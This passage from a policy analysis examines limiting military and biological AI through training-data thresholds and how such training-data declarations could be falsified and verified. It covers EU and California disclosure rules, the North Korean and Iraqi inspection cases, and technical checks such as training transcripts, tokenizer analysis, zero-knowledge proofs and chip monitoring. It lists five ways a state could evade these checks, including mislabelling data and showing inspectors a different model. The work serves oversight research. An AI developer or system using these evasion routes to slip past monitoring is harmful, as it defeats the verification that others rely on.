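The main argument for data controls is that almost any laboratory can now afford the computing to train a useful protein model, but few have the specialists and facilities to produce data on what a virus does. A regulator would therefore have fewer places to watch. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* supports the premise, stating that biological models need curated, laboratory-validated data, which is difficult to produce. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies expect biological AI tools to keep depending on large datasets.

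Laboratories in the United States generate most of the data in the higher levels, according to the summary of *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, an interview with two of the proposal's designers. American rules alone could therefore cover much of it for now, but Bloomfield and colleagues say the scheme can last only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

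High production costs protect a dataset only until someone copies it. Hidden markers in the data could help officials trace a leak but not undo it, and Bloomfield and colleagues admit that such markers are difficult to keep intact when the data is edited.

The levels also assume, perhaps wrongly, that a model learns abilities close to what its data describes, and that laboratory measurements of how viruses behave matter more than their sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several existing models predict from sequences alone how well a virus functions. If large models can generalise that far, the most dangerous abilities could come from data in the lowest levels, much of which is already public.

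### What leaving out viruses achieved

The best evidence that the type of data matters comes from models whose developers excluded certain types. Bloomfield and colleagues report that excluding viral proteins from ESM3's training data noticeably reduced its scores on virus-related tests. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect organisms with complex cells, including humans, and the model did poorly at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. It was also worse at modeling those viruses' sequences in general, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*.

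Excluding certain types of data from training can change a model's abilities but may not change its training compute much, so a compute threshold would apply equally to the filtered and unfiltered versions. A rule based on the type of data could distinguish them.

However, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) concludes that filtering is not enough by itself, because later training can restore what a developer left out. These developers also excluded data voluntarily because they wanted their models to be worse at something, whereas a military laboratory would usually want its models to be better at it.

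### Which military data is scarce?

A military data threshold would have to apply to data that is hard to get and hard to replace. Four kinds matter most for the models discussed so far.

| Data | Scarce? | Main holders | Can others copy or generate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images of weapons | Combat images, yes; ordinary photographs, no | Armies at war and their contractors | Easy to copy; simulation can replace some of it |
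| Intercepted communications | Yes | Signals-intelligence agencies | Easy to copy if shared; invented conversations hold no real intelligence |
| Exploit collections | Exploits for secret flaws, yes; published ones, no | Intelligence agencies, criminals and security firms | Easy to copy; strong models can write new ones |
| Simulated networks for hacking practice | No | Security firms, universities and governments | Easy to copy and build |

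**Images of weapons.** Ukraine's 5 million labelled frames are the best-known collection, but they amount to only about 46 hours of video at 30 frames a second. Footage is plentiful. Labelling it and covering enough variety of equipment, weather and camouflage take far more work. Large multimodal models can already do some of the labelling, so the shortage of labelled images will probably ease first.

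A threshold could be based on the number of labelled frames of military equipment. A threshold of 100,000 frames would cover the Ukrainian collection but not the 608 warship images in the Zhousidun dataset, regardless of the compute used on either. However, Gupta and colleagues thought a small set of real drone images might turn their weak detector into a powerful one. A threshold low enough to cover that addition, perhaps 1,000 frames, would also cover student projects and military museums. The rule would also have to specify whether a rotated copy or a computer-generated scene counts as a new image.

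The case that data is scarce is strongest for intercepted communications. An outsider can't easily reproduce the 100 billion words that Unit 8200 collected from Palestinian conversations. A language model could write large amounts of dialogue in the same dialect, which might help with transcription or translation, but it couldn't supply facts about who had met whom.

Some intelligence data is for sale, though. The Department of Justice cites a 2024 investigation in which *WIRED* bought phone-location records from an American data broker and followed people in and around US military sites in Germany. The records included up to 189 devices inside Büchel Air Base, which reportedly stores American nuclear weapons, and nearly 2,000 at Ramstein. By device count alone, the Büchel records would have fallen below the bulk-data rule's threshold of 1,000. The rule therefore covers any amount of location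 data for a list of sensitive government locations. Location records like these are the main military intelligence data to which an existing data threshold applies, and officials decided that a numerical threshold was unsuitable for the most sensitive of them.

**Exploits.** Security researchers publish many exploits once the software maker has fixed the flaw. Exploits for unreported flaws are much rarer, and their holders keep them secret, but the files are small and a thief can copy them in seconds. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that most experts believe came from the US National Security Agency, and about a month later the WannaCry attack used one of them to spread around the world.

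Exploits are also becoming less scarce because models can write them. Each exploit that a model like Claude Mythos Preview writes could become a training example, so a limit on collecting exploits would do little to constrain a laboratory that could generate its own.

**Simulated networks** are software, and a competent team can build as many as it wants. The amount of data barely depends on the number of networks, because a model produces new data every time it practises. On a single network like AISI's, 700 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each could generate up to 70 billion tokens, fourteen times as much text as Cisco used for its security model. A data threshold would have to count attempts, which in effect means counting compute again.

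### Owning the data and asking for it

The BDL scheme works because researchers have to request the data from a holder who can refuse, keep a log, or require them to work on a monitored computer. A government can punish anyone who bypasses the rules.

Ukraine already controls foreign companies' access to its combat images in a similar way. But no one controls the access of Ukraine's own army, which collects and stores the images and trains models on them. The same is true of Unit 8200 and its intercepts. A state that owns the data doesn't have to ask anyone for access.

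A cap on the data a state may hold would also interfere with much more than AI. Armies record drone video to find targets and review missions, and intelligence agencies keep intercepts because analysts need them. To comply, a state would have to delete records it wanted for other reasons or promise to keep them from its own AI developers.

States also have reasons to gather more data. *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, from the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, makes this case. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, argues that American biological data is too fragmented and calls for a new framework for managed access to it. A government that sees data as a strategic resource may well restrict a rival's access, as the bulk-data rule does, but it is unlikely to limit its own collection.

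*The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that state-controlled datasets also make it hard for outsiders to judge a model's abilities. Chan and colleagues expect AI to give well-resourced states a smaller relative boost than it gives less capable groups. But they say even a modest improvement could matter more when a state combines it with its own specialists, laboratories and data.

Limits on transfer are more realistic. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that no country gains from the spread of dangerous biological abilities, and a similar argument could apply to some military data. States could agree not to give armed groups or third countries more than a set amount of labelled combat images or unpublished exploits, and they could enforce this on their own companies through export law. This would slow the spread of military models but leave the data's owners free to train whatever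 they like. Countries without recent combat experience might object that it preserves the lead of those that have fought.

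## How could a state misreport what a model was trained on?

Limits on compute and data both depend on a training-data declaration, in which a developer or state says what data went into a model. Chip records can't replace it because they don't show which data the chips processed. No treaty requires states to declare the training data of military models. Companies have begun publishing summaries of the training data for civilian models, but these are far too vague to support a domain threshold.

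### What a declaration would have to contain

For each stage of training, a verifier would need to know which datasets the developer used, where they came from, how many tokens the model processed (including repeats), and when the stage took place, because later training can restore abilities that a developer filtered out earlier. The state would also have to name any model the developer started from or used to generate training data, and give the same details for each. The verifier would also need the number of parameters to convert token counts into operations.

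An invented declaration for an intelligence agency's model with 170 billion parameters might look like this:

| Stage, in order | Data | Tokens processed | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pre-training | Web text and code | 10 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 2. Continued training | Intercepted conversations | 140 billion | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| 3. Reinforcement learning | 1,000 attempts at attacking simulated networks | 100 billion | 1.4 × 10^23 |

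The third stage takes more compute per token because the model has to generate each token before training on it. Stages 2 and 3 each exceed 10^23 operations, but together they make up less than 3% of the total. If the agency had started from another developer's model, stage 1 would describe that developer's work, and the agency might not know the details.

### What the EU and California ask for

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and other sources, at every stage from pre-training to fine-tuning. A company that modifies someone else's model names the original model and describes only the data it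 added.

The categories are sensible, but the form requires very little information about amounts. For text, the provider ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. For a model with 170 billion parameters, one pass through a dataset in the middle range takes between 10^21 and 10^25 operations, so the box doesn't show whether training used more than 10^23. The Commission chose not to require the exact mix of sources, partly to protect trade secrets. The form also doesn't require the number of passes, the order of training or the compute.

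A provider must name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of that type used in training. The 200 billion tokens of protein sequence in xTrimoPGLM's training data would make up 2% of a 10-trillion-token public text collection. If the provider counted proteins as text, it could describe the dataset in general terms without naming it.

The California law AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI offered to the public there. Its central requirement is to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3111*). Mondaq lists some of the twelve items the summary must cover, including the sources and owners of the data and the number of data points. An earlier version of the bill would have required a description of each dataset, according to the law firm ECJ. Crowell's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure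 by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism.

Neither the AI Act nor California's law would cover most military models, because both have military exemptions. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes California's as covering national-security, military and defence systems available only to federal entities.

### How developers have complied

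In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for EU summaries of training content from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They graded five documents from other developers against 242 criteria. Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, did best, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 document got a D and an F. To the question of whether it had used public data, Microsoft answered that it follows the laws on personal information. Microsoft had not labelled this document as its EU summary, so the comparison may be a little unfair.

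More summaries appeared before enforcement began on 2 August 2026. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group where two of the graders work, reports mostly C grades for transparency. The form asks providers for the main websites they crawled, but none had listed them. Most named Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, without giving the edition, so nobody can reconstruct what the model was trained on. The group found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax.

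OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a typical filing from a large company. OpenAI chose the largest size range for text, images, audio and video. It named only one dataset, Common Crawl, and described the websites by type, such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories". It also reported training on synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and on material made by hired professionals. A reader can't tell from this how much security data Astra was trained on, or whether its training included hacking tasks.

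In late August the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rule, sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 of them went to companies that had not published a detailed summary, but Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) counts more than 30 recipients in all, including those asked about safety.

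The Californian disclosures are similar. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had posted theirs by 1 January, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's as broad and general. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets, according to Sokhansanj.

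Apertus shows that a developer can fill in the EU form properly, but it comes from a public project whose developers want to be open about their data. A defence ministry would have even more reason than OpenAI to be vague.

### Five kinds of false declaration

Vagueness is a bigger problem than falsehood in these civilian summaries. If an agreement between rival states required exact figures, a state that wanted to exceed a limit would have to report a false figure.

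| False declaration | What becomes false | Independent record that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Calling domain data general | Domain share, and so domain compute | Records of where the data came from and who handled it |
| Leaving out a dataset or a later stage | Tokens processed; total compute too, if a whole stage is missing | Chip-use logs, electricity use, cloud bills |
| Dividing the work among several models | The claim that the models are separate projects | Shared chips, staff, budgets and users |
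| Hiding descent from another model | Total compute and training history | The parent developer's records; similarities between the two models |
| Showing inspectors a different model | The identity of the model in use | Deployment records; a comparison with the copy in service |

The agency in the example could move the intercepted conversations into stage 1 and call them web text. The declared domain compute would fall by half, but total compute would not change, so the chip records would match the false declaration. Only someone who knew how the text had been collected could dispute the label. Two governments may also honestly disagree about what counts as intelligence data, as regulators could about "primarily" biological data, and such a disagreement isn't evidence of lying.

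Omitting stage 2 would lower the declared total by 1.4%. Estimates of chip utilisation are much less precise than that, so comparing total compute with total chip capacity probably wouldn't reveal the omission. The dates might, because stage 2 would keep 768 A100 chips busy for about three weeks at 30% utilisation, and the agency would have to explain what they were doing.

Splitting the training between models is harder to call a lie, because every number can be accurate. Two models, each trained on half the archive, would take about 7 × 10^22 operations each, so neither would reach a reporting threshold of 10^23. A training rule could add up each developer's domain compute over a year, much as the US bulk-data rule adds up transfers.

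A civilian AI team has already concealed that its model was derived from another. In 2024 a small team linked to Stanford University released Llama3-V, an image-reading model that it said it had built itself, cheaply. The model turned out to be largely a copy of one from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. One clue was that Llama3-V could read ancient characters on bamboo slips, a skill the Chinese developers had taught their model using unpublished scans. The team apologised and withdrew Llama3-V.

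A military laboratory that did the same would report only its own contribution, which for a model like ChatBIT is a tiny fraction of the total. A model can also derive from another by training on its output. OpenAI says that Astra isn't a modification of an earlier model, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) contains the same assurance, but Astra learned from text that its predecessors wrote. A declaration that covered only inherited weights would omit that text.

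A state could show inspectors a different model from the one it uses, and everything it declares may be true of the model they see. This is harder to detect because honest developers also keep many versions, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Google has published a single summary for a whole family of models. The AI Accountability Lab often couldn't tell which models a summary covered. A useful declaration would therefore have to list every version in service.

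### Mistakes and secrets

Some false figures are honest errors. For example, Hugging Face's summary for its SmolLM3 model left out one field about synthetic data and put its answer in the next one, which made two entries wrong. Developers also cannot know everything in a large web crawl. The larger such mistakes can be, the less a verifier can conclude from a discrepancy.

Nuclear accounting also has trouble separating honest error from deception. In 1996 the US Department of Energy published the history of its plutonium since the 1940s. According to its records, the government had made or acquired about 111 tonnes. Even after allowing for known uses and losses, the stocks were 2.8 tonnes short. The department blamed mainly poor early measurements and records. The missing plutonium would make several hundred bombs, but few people concluded that someone had stolen it. Honest errors tend to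 go in both directions, so a state whose mistakes always put its models below the threshold deserves more suspicion than one that sometimes reports too much.

A state can also keep a source secret without saying anything false, by refusing to name it. According to a comparison by the blogger Maynard, Google's EU summary answers only three of the six questions about sources. Maynard reads the blanks as "not stated" rather than "no". Blankvoort and colleagues recommend that developers say explicitly when a section doesn't apply. A form for states should go further and offer "none", "unknown" and "withheld" as separate answers.

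An intelligence agency might admit to training on 140 billion tokens of intercepted conversation without saying whose calls it had recorded. If it wouldn't disclose even the type and amount of data, the verifier could count the withheld data as domain data until the state showed otherwise. The EU is considering something similar for copyright. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) lists options that include a rebuttable presumption that a developer used protected content, record-keeping duties and independent audits.

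The EU can fine a company for a misleading answer, but no comparable authority can fine a rival state, so what matters is whether the other side can show that the state's declaration is false. Two arms-control cases illustrate how this has happened.

### North Korea's plutonium, 1992

In May 1992 North Korea gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) its first declaration of nuclear material. The country said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb, from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

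IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plant and sent the samples for analysis. Plutonium contains a small amount of an isotope that slowly decays into americium. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate, so the amount present shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to at least three separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium and waste that North Korea presented also didn't match, which meant there had to be more of both somewhere.

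American satellite photographs showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared waste. The IAEA asked to inspect them in February 1993, but North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had shown the declaration was false, but they could not say how much plutonium was missing. US intelligence later judged that there was enough for one or possibly two bombs.

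Inspectors might have settled the matter by measuring the spent fuel still in the reactor, because its composition showed how long it had been there. In 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel without letting the IAEA set aside and measure selected rods, and the agency reported that it could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history.

### Iraq's biological weapons, 1991 to 1995

The UN Security Council's ceasefire terms after the 1991 Gulf War required Iraq to declare its biological weapons, and Iraq declared that it had none. When the first UN biological inspectors arrived that August, Iraq admitted to military research but still denied making weapons. It described Al Hakam, its main production site, as an animal feed plant.

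The inspectors, from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), got their best evidence from foreign suppliers' records. These showed that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, most of it in 1988. About 17 tonnes were missing. Iraq said the imports were for hospitals, but its hospitals needed at most a few hundred kilograms a year. Hospitals also buy growth medium in small packs because it spoils after opening, and Iraq had bought large drums.

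Under pressure from UNSCOM, Iraq admitted on 1 July 1995 that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk, but it still denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then led inspectors to a large store of documents on a chicken farm and admitted that it had filled missile warheads and more than 150 bombs with biological agents.

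Iraq said it had secretly destroyed these weapons in 1991. It had kept few records, so inspectors could never confirm the quantities, and this uncertainty became part of the case for the 2003 invasion. The American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded in 2004 that Iraq had probably destroyed them as it said. Iraq's claim, though largely true, had been very hard to believe because its earlier declarations were false.

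### What is different about data

The americium in the North Korean samples gave a date that the state couldn't change, but training tokens carry no comparable record. Trained weights may keep faint traces of the data, and some technical checks look for them, but no known measurement of a finished model gives its domain share the way americium gives a date.

Data, unlike plutonium, can also be stolen or diverted without leaving a shortage. A plant that diverts plutonium has less of it left, and inspectors search its accounts for the loss. If a ministry copies an archive to another computing centre, the original remains complete, so inspectors could examine every file in the declared store without learning about the copy.

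Claims that data was deleted are harder to check. Inspectors dug up fragments of the bombs Iraq had destroyed, but the numbers remained in dispute. A deleted dataset may leave only a log entry written by the state itself. A government that really had erased its intercepts would have as much trouble proving it as Iraq did. Privacy rules often require deletion, so it isn't necessarily suspicious. For a verifier to check a declaration later, the state would need to preserve its training data, or at least a tamper-evident record of it, before any dispute arises.

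The Iraqi imports are the closest parallel to what a verifier could do with AI. Chips and electricity correspond roughly to growth medium, and a state that used far more computing than its declared models needed would have to explain the difference. But growth medium has few uses, while the same chips can run a weather forecast or train a targeting model, so this check would expose undeclared computing more easily than mislabelled data.

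Insiders can expose a false declaration about training data as readily as one about weapons. Security sources told journalists about Unit 8200's language model. A log of the chips' activity would not have shown whose words the model was trained on.

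## How could an inspector check a training-data declaration?

An inspector who could see all of a developer's training records could check a training-data declaration fairly well. Without that access, the checks are much weaker. Armies and intelligence agencies are the developers least likely to grant it. Researchers have proposed ways to check records without reading them, but they have tested these methods mainly on small models, and nobody seems to have tried any of them on a classified model.

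### Training records

Developers of large models routinely save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, at intervals during training. Each checkpoint results from the one before it and the data the model processed in between. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that the developer keep a transcript of the run, with the data in order, the settings and the checkpoints. A verifier would repeat the training from one checkpoint to see whether it led to the next. The verifier would do this for only a few segments, because repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original.

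The verifier asks for a hash of each file in advance to stop the developer from rewriting the transcript later. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It changes if the file changes, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tested this approach on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. The verifier needs the data, the code, the checkpoints and chips that can repeat part of the training. The procedure works roughly like this:

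1. The developer hashes every item of data and uses the hashes to generate the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one item would change the whole order, so it is very hard to invent a different dataset that fits the same checkpoints.
2. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint had memorised the data that the developer says the model had just processed. A model predicts recently processed text slightly better than comparable new text, and this advantage fades as training continues.
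3. The verifier looks for unusually large changes in the weights between checkpoints, which suggest undeclared training.
4. The verifier repeats the suspicious segments, along with some random ones.

If the verifier samples 1% of the data, steps 1 and 2 take about 1.3% of the original training compute. In the experiments, the memorisation test could detect that a run had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data. It could not detect added data, because the verifier doesn't know which text to look for. Steps 3 and 4 did detect added data when Choi and colleagues mixed 5% computer code into one segment of a run on web pages. The weights changed by an unusual amount, and repeating the declared training gave a different result, though small additions can still go unnoticed.

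If the intelligence agency in the invented declaration left out its 140 billion tokens of intercepted conversation, retraining from one checkpoint on the declared data would not reproduce the next. But retraining would not catch the agency if it included the intercepts and labelled them web text, because the same data would reproduce the checkpoint exactly.

The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates its data during training and nobody can hash that data beforehand. It therefore wouldn't cover the agency's hacking exercises. Choi and colleagues tested only language models, the largest with 1 billion parameters. They warn that the memorisation test may need adapting for image models, such as vehicle detectors, which process the same pictures many times.

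Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a more continuous record. A program that runs alongside the training takes a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, adds a hash of the data and signs the entry. The entries form a chain, so removing one breaks the record. The program also replays a random 1% of the updates to check that the declared data produces the recorded change. If k updates are false, the chance that the replays miss all of them is:

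0.99^k

This is about 5% for 300 false updates and about 0.004% for 1,000. Training on 140 billion tokens would take about 285,000 updates at the batch size Choi and colleagues used.

Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. They detected added, removed and swapped data almost every time the amount was large enough to corrupt a model's behaviour. Keeping the record slowed training of the largest model by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. A verifier can also check whether the training included a particular text, so a government could find out whether a rival had trained on a document that the government already held.

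The main weakness is the signing program. The developer runs it on its own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge its behaviour. That assumption is reasonable for public leaderboards of research models, one of the uses they designed the system for, but much less safe against a state with its own cyber agency. The speed tests also used only two chips, while the largest training runs use many thousands.

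### Tests on the finished model

A verifier without the training records may still have the model's weights, or at least be able to query it. Several tests are meant to infer the training data using that access.

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular text, usually by checking whether the model predicts it unusually well. But a model can also predict some text well without having trained on it, and a large model that has processed a document only once may retain little trace of it. The standard tests have often done little better than guessing on large language models. The inspector also needs a copy of the text, and few governments have copies of the communications their rivals have intercepted.

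For a domain threshold, it is more useful to know what proportion of the training data came from the field. An inspector could estimate this by training many reference models on known mixtures of data and seeing which one the suspect model most resembles. Researchers have mostly done this with small models, since each reference model needs its own training run.

In 2024, Jonathan Hayase and colleagues found a source of evidence that is easier to use, the model's tokenizer. Many language models use a tokenizer that builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most common pair of neighbouring symbols. The order of the merges therefore reflects how often each pair occurred in the tokenizer's training data. Given sample text for each category, such as English, Arabic or Python code, their method calculates which mixture best explains that order. They estimated that about 60% of the data used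 to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code, and that 39% of the data used to train GPT-4o's was in languages other than English.

Those figures describe the data that trained the tokenizer, which may differ from the data that trained the model. A fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's tokenizer, so an inspector could use ChatBIT's tokenizer to learn about Meta's data but not about the Chinese military dialogues. The method doesn't work for image detectors or for most protein models, which treat each amino acid as one token. It is also almost certainly too coarse for very large models, where the relevant share of the training data can be as small as 0.01%.

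Recovering likely training data from the weights works best on fine-tuned models. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues compared a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, then searched a large public text collection for documents that would have pushed the weights in the same direction. On a news-sorting task, a model trained on the documents they found was right 80% of the time, compared with 65% for random documents and 88% for the real data. The search found text that resembled the training data, which could be enough to show that someone had adapted a chatbot to naval intelligence. The method requires the model's weights from before fine-tuning and a public collection containing similar material.

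These tests can give an inspector a reason to ask more questions, but not a measurement of domain compute.

### Signed records and secure hardware

A digital signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed claims about a model's datasets, code, settings and chips, each tied to the hash of the finished model file. An inspector could hash the file on a military computer to see whether it was the declared model. This check is quick and exact, but it doesn't show that the claims are true, because a state can sign a false statement.

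The signature would be stronger evidence if it came from hardware the state couldn't control. Some leading AI chips already offer confidential computing, which isolates a computation from the machine's owner and produces a signed statement of which code ran. In principle, such a chip could confirm that it trained a model on files with particular hashes. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford survey, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think this kind of check could be rolled out fairly quickly on chips that already have the feature.

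Adding new verification features to chips would be much slower. Harack and colleagues expect it to take several years, and note that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. This is a serious problem between rivals, because a Chinese ministry would have to trust features designed by Nvidia, or an American agency features designed by Huawei.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, Baker, Kulp and colleagues think features built into chips would give the most complete view of what the chips did, and could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But they also list unsolved technical problems, untrusted suppliers and the possible need to replace insecure chips as obstacles. They expect that it will be possible to circumvent technical checks until research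 on them advances substantially.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove that it had trained a model on the dataset it hashed earlier, without showing anyone the weights or the data. This would suit a secret model well if producing the proof took less computation.

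*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a model produced a given output, proofs that every training step followed the declared procedure, and proofs of a single property of the training. Proving every step would be the most useful for checking a training-data declaration, but it takes a great deal of computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is long, often randomised, and orders of magnitude more complex than running a model.

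*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, an early system for deep networks. Kaizen needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, proving a run of 18,000 steps, the length of the GPT-2 experiment, would take about six months. Liu and Sharma cite a faster system that takes under a second per update at 10 million parameters, but they still consider it too slow for large models.

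Some kinds of fine-tuning are easier to prove, because the developer trains a small set of added weights and leaves the base model unchanged. VeriLoRA proves one such step on a model with 13 billion parameters, the size of ChatBIT, in about 250 seconds. Proving 1,000 steps would take about three days on one A100. A proof may therefore already be practical for small military adaptations of open models, but only if the developer used this type of fine-tuning.

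Proving what a model can do takes less computation. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses any test text, then proves how well those weights predict the text. Proving the main operations takes 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion, and the auditor can check a proof in under half a second. These times do not yet cover a complete proof.

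Liang and colleagues' proof gives no direct evidence of what data the developer used. Still, if a model declared as general-purpose predicted military radio traffic far better than similar models did, an inspector would have grounds to doubt the declaration.

The most ambitious proposal is in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026). The developer commits in advance to its data, starting weights and training procedure. Network devices record traffic between the machines, and the chips hash selected intermediate results as they work. The auditor then picks steps at random, and the developer must prove that the declared procedure produced the results of those steps. If an error affected 1% of the entries in a result, checking 4,605 entries at random would almost certainly reveal it.

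The proofs could also enforce a limit on data. The developer would promise that a public classifier flags less than a set share of the dataset and prove this on a random sample without showing the documents. A sample of 100,000 documents would measure a share of 1.4% to within about 0.1 percentage points. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes related work on certifying statistical properties of training data without revealing examples.

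The classifier is the weak part of this check for military data because it could not reliably pick out intercepted phone calls, though it could recognise protein sequences almost perfectly. If it wrongly flags one document in a thousand, an inspector will estimate a true share of 0.01% as about 0.11%, eleven times the real figure.

Peigné and colleagues estimate that their system would add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters. Baker and colleagues estimated that existing methods would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training itself. But no one has built the new system. Peigné and colleagues expect a proof of concept to take about three years and list thirteen open problems. They consider proving the backward pass at a useful scale the riskiest. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or training spread across several data centres.

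### Watching data centres

Monitoring chips can limit how much undeclared training a state does, even if nobody knows what the chips are processing. In Shavit's proposal, firmware on each chip would pause it briefly at random times, copy the weights in its memory and store a hash of them. Inspectors would pick chips at random, check them for tampering and collect the hashes. The state would then have to produce a training transcript that accounted for each hash. Chip-making states would also track who bought the chips, so that nobody could build up a hidden stock.

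The number of inspections depends on the chance q that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip, inspectors need about:

inspections = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − q)

If the threshold is 10^23 operations and a state owns 1,000 H100 chips, three or four chips, or about 0.32% of the total, could reach it in a year. Shavit assumes that each chip used in the training run stores a snapshot every ten days on average, which gives it a 95% chance of holding one from the past month. The chance q that a randomly chosen chip holds such a snapshot is therefore about 0.3%, and inspectors need about 760 inspections a year.

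| Threshold (operations) | Inspections a year, 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 (arithmetic) | 760 | 76,000 | 7.6 million |
| 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 (Google's PaLM) | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 (projected model) | too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |

The guarantee applies only to runs at least twice as large as the threshold, because a snapshot taken earlier doesn't show that the run passed the threshold. For a worldwide threshold of 10^25, Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could do the work, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and 1,000 inspections per inspector a year. On the same assumptions, a threshold of 10^23 would need about 23,000 inspectors.

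Other designs avoid changing the chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes devices that capture the traffic between machines. Verifiers, working on computers with no outside connection, would later compare random samples of this traffic with records the developer had committed to in advance. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only months of focused work to design and install, though they say the cost and difficulty at scale are unknown. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes finding a property that running a model naturally has and frontier training lacks. A data centre could then show that it was not training a frontier model without revealing what it was running.

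None of these checks works for small models. Baker and colleagues analyse only the use of thousands of chips for several months. Even 1,000 H100s running for two months at 30% utilisation would do about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, sixteen times the biology threshold. One server with eight H100s could train a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion words of intercepts in about a month. A vehicle detector needs only one A100, which draws about 400 watts, less than an electric kettle.

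Shavit acknowledges that his system does not apply to small-scale training, and says that enforcing rules on such training through hardware would mean policing people's personal computers.

### Inspectors, intelligence and whistle-blowers

People can often find out where a dataset came from. An inspector who visits a laboratory can ask who labelled the images, compare invoices with the declared datasets and interview engineers separately to see whether their accounts agree. Intelligence agencies can look for signs of undeclared projects without the declaring state's consent. A whistle-blower may know that a file marked "web text" came from a listening station.

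Baker and colleagues treat interviews, intelligence and whistle-blower programmes as separate layers of verification, alongside chip features, network devices and sensors such as power meters. States have used the first three in other fields and could start using them for AI with little preparation. Nobody has measured how often they would uncover a false declaration about training data. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

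Human sources are more useful for checking large projects than small ones. Training a frontier model takes hundreds of staff, and a state would struggle to keep a false declaration secret among them. But a few engineers can train a targeting model. A whistle-blower in a classified programme would probably also be committing a serious crime at home. Baker and colleagues suggest narrow, private reporting channels, but a state would have to allow its own officials to use them.

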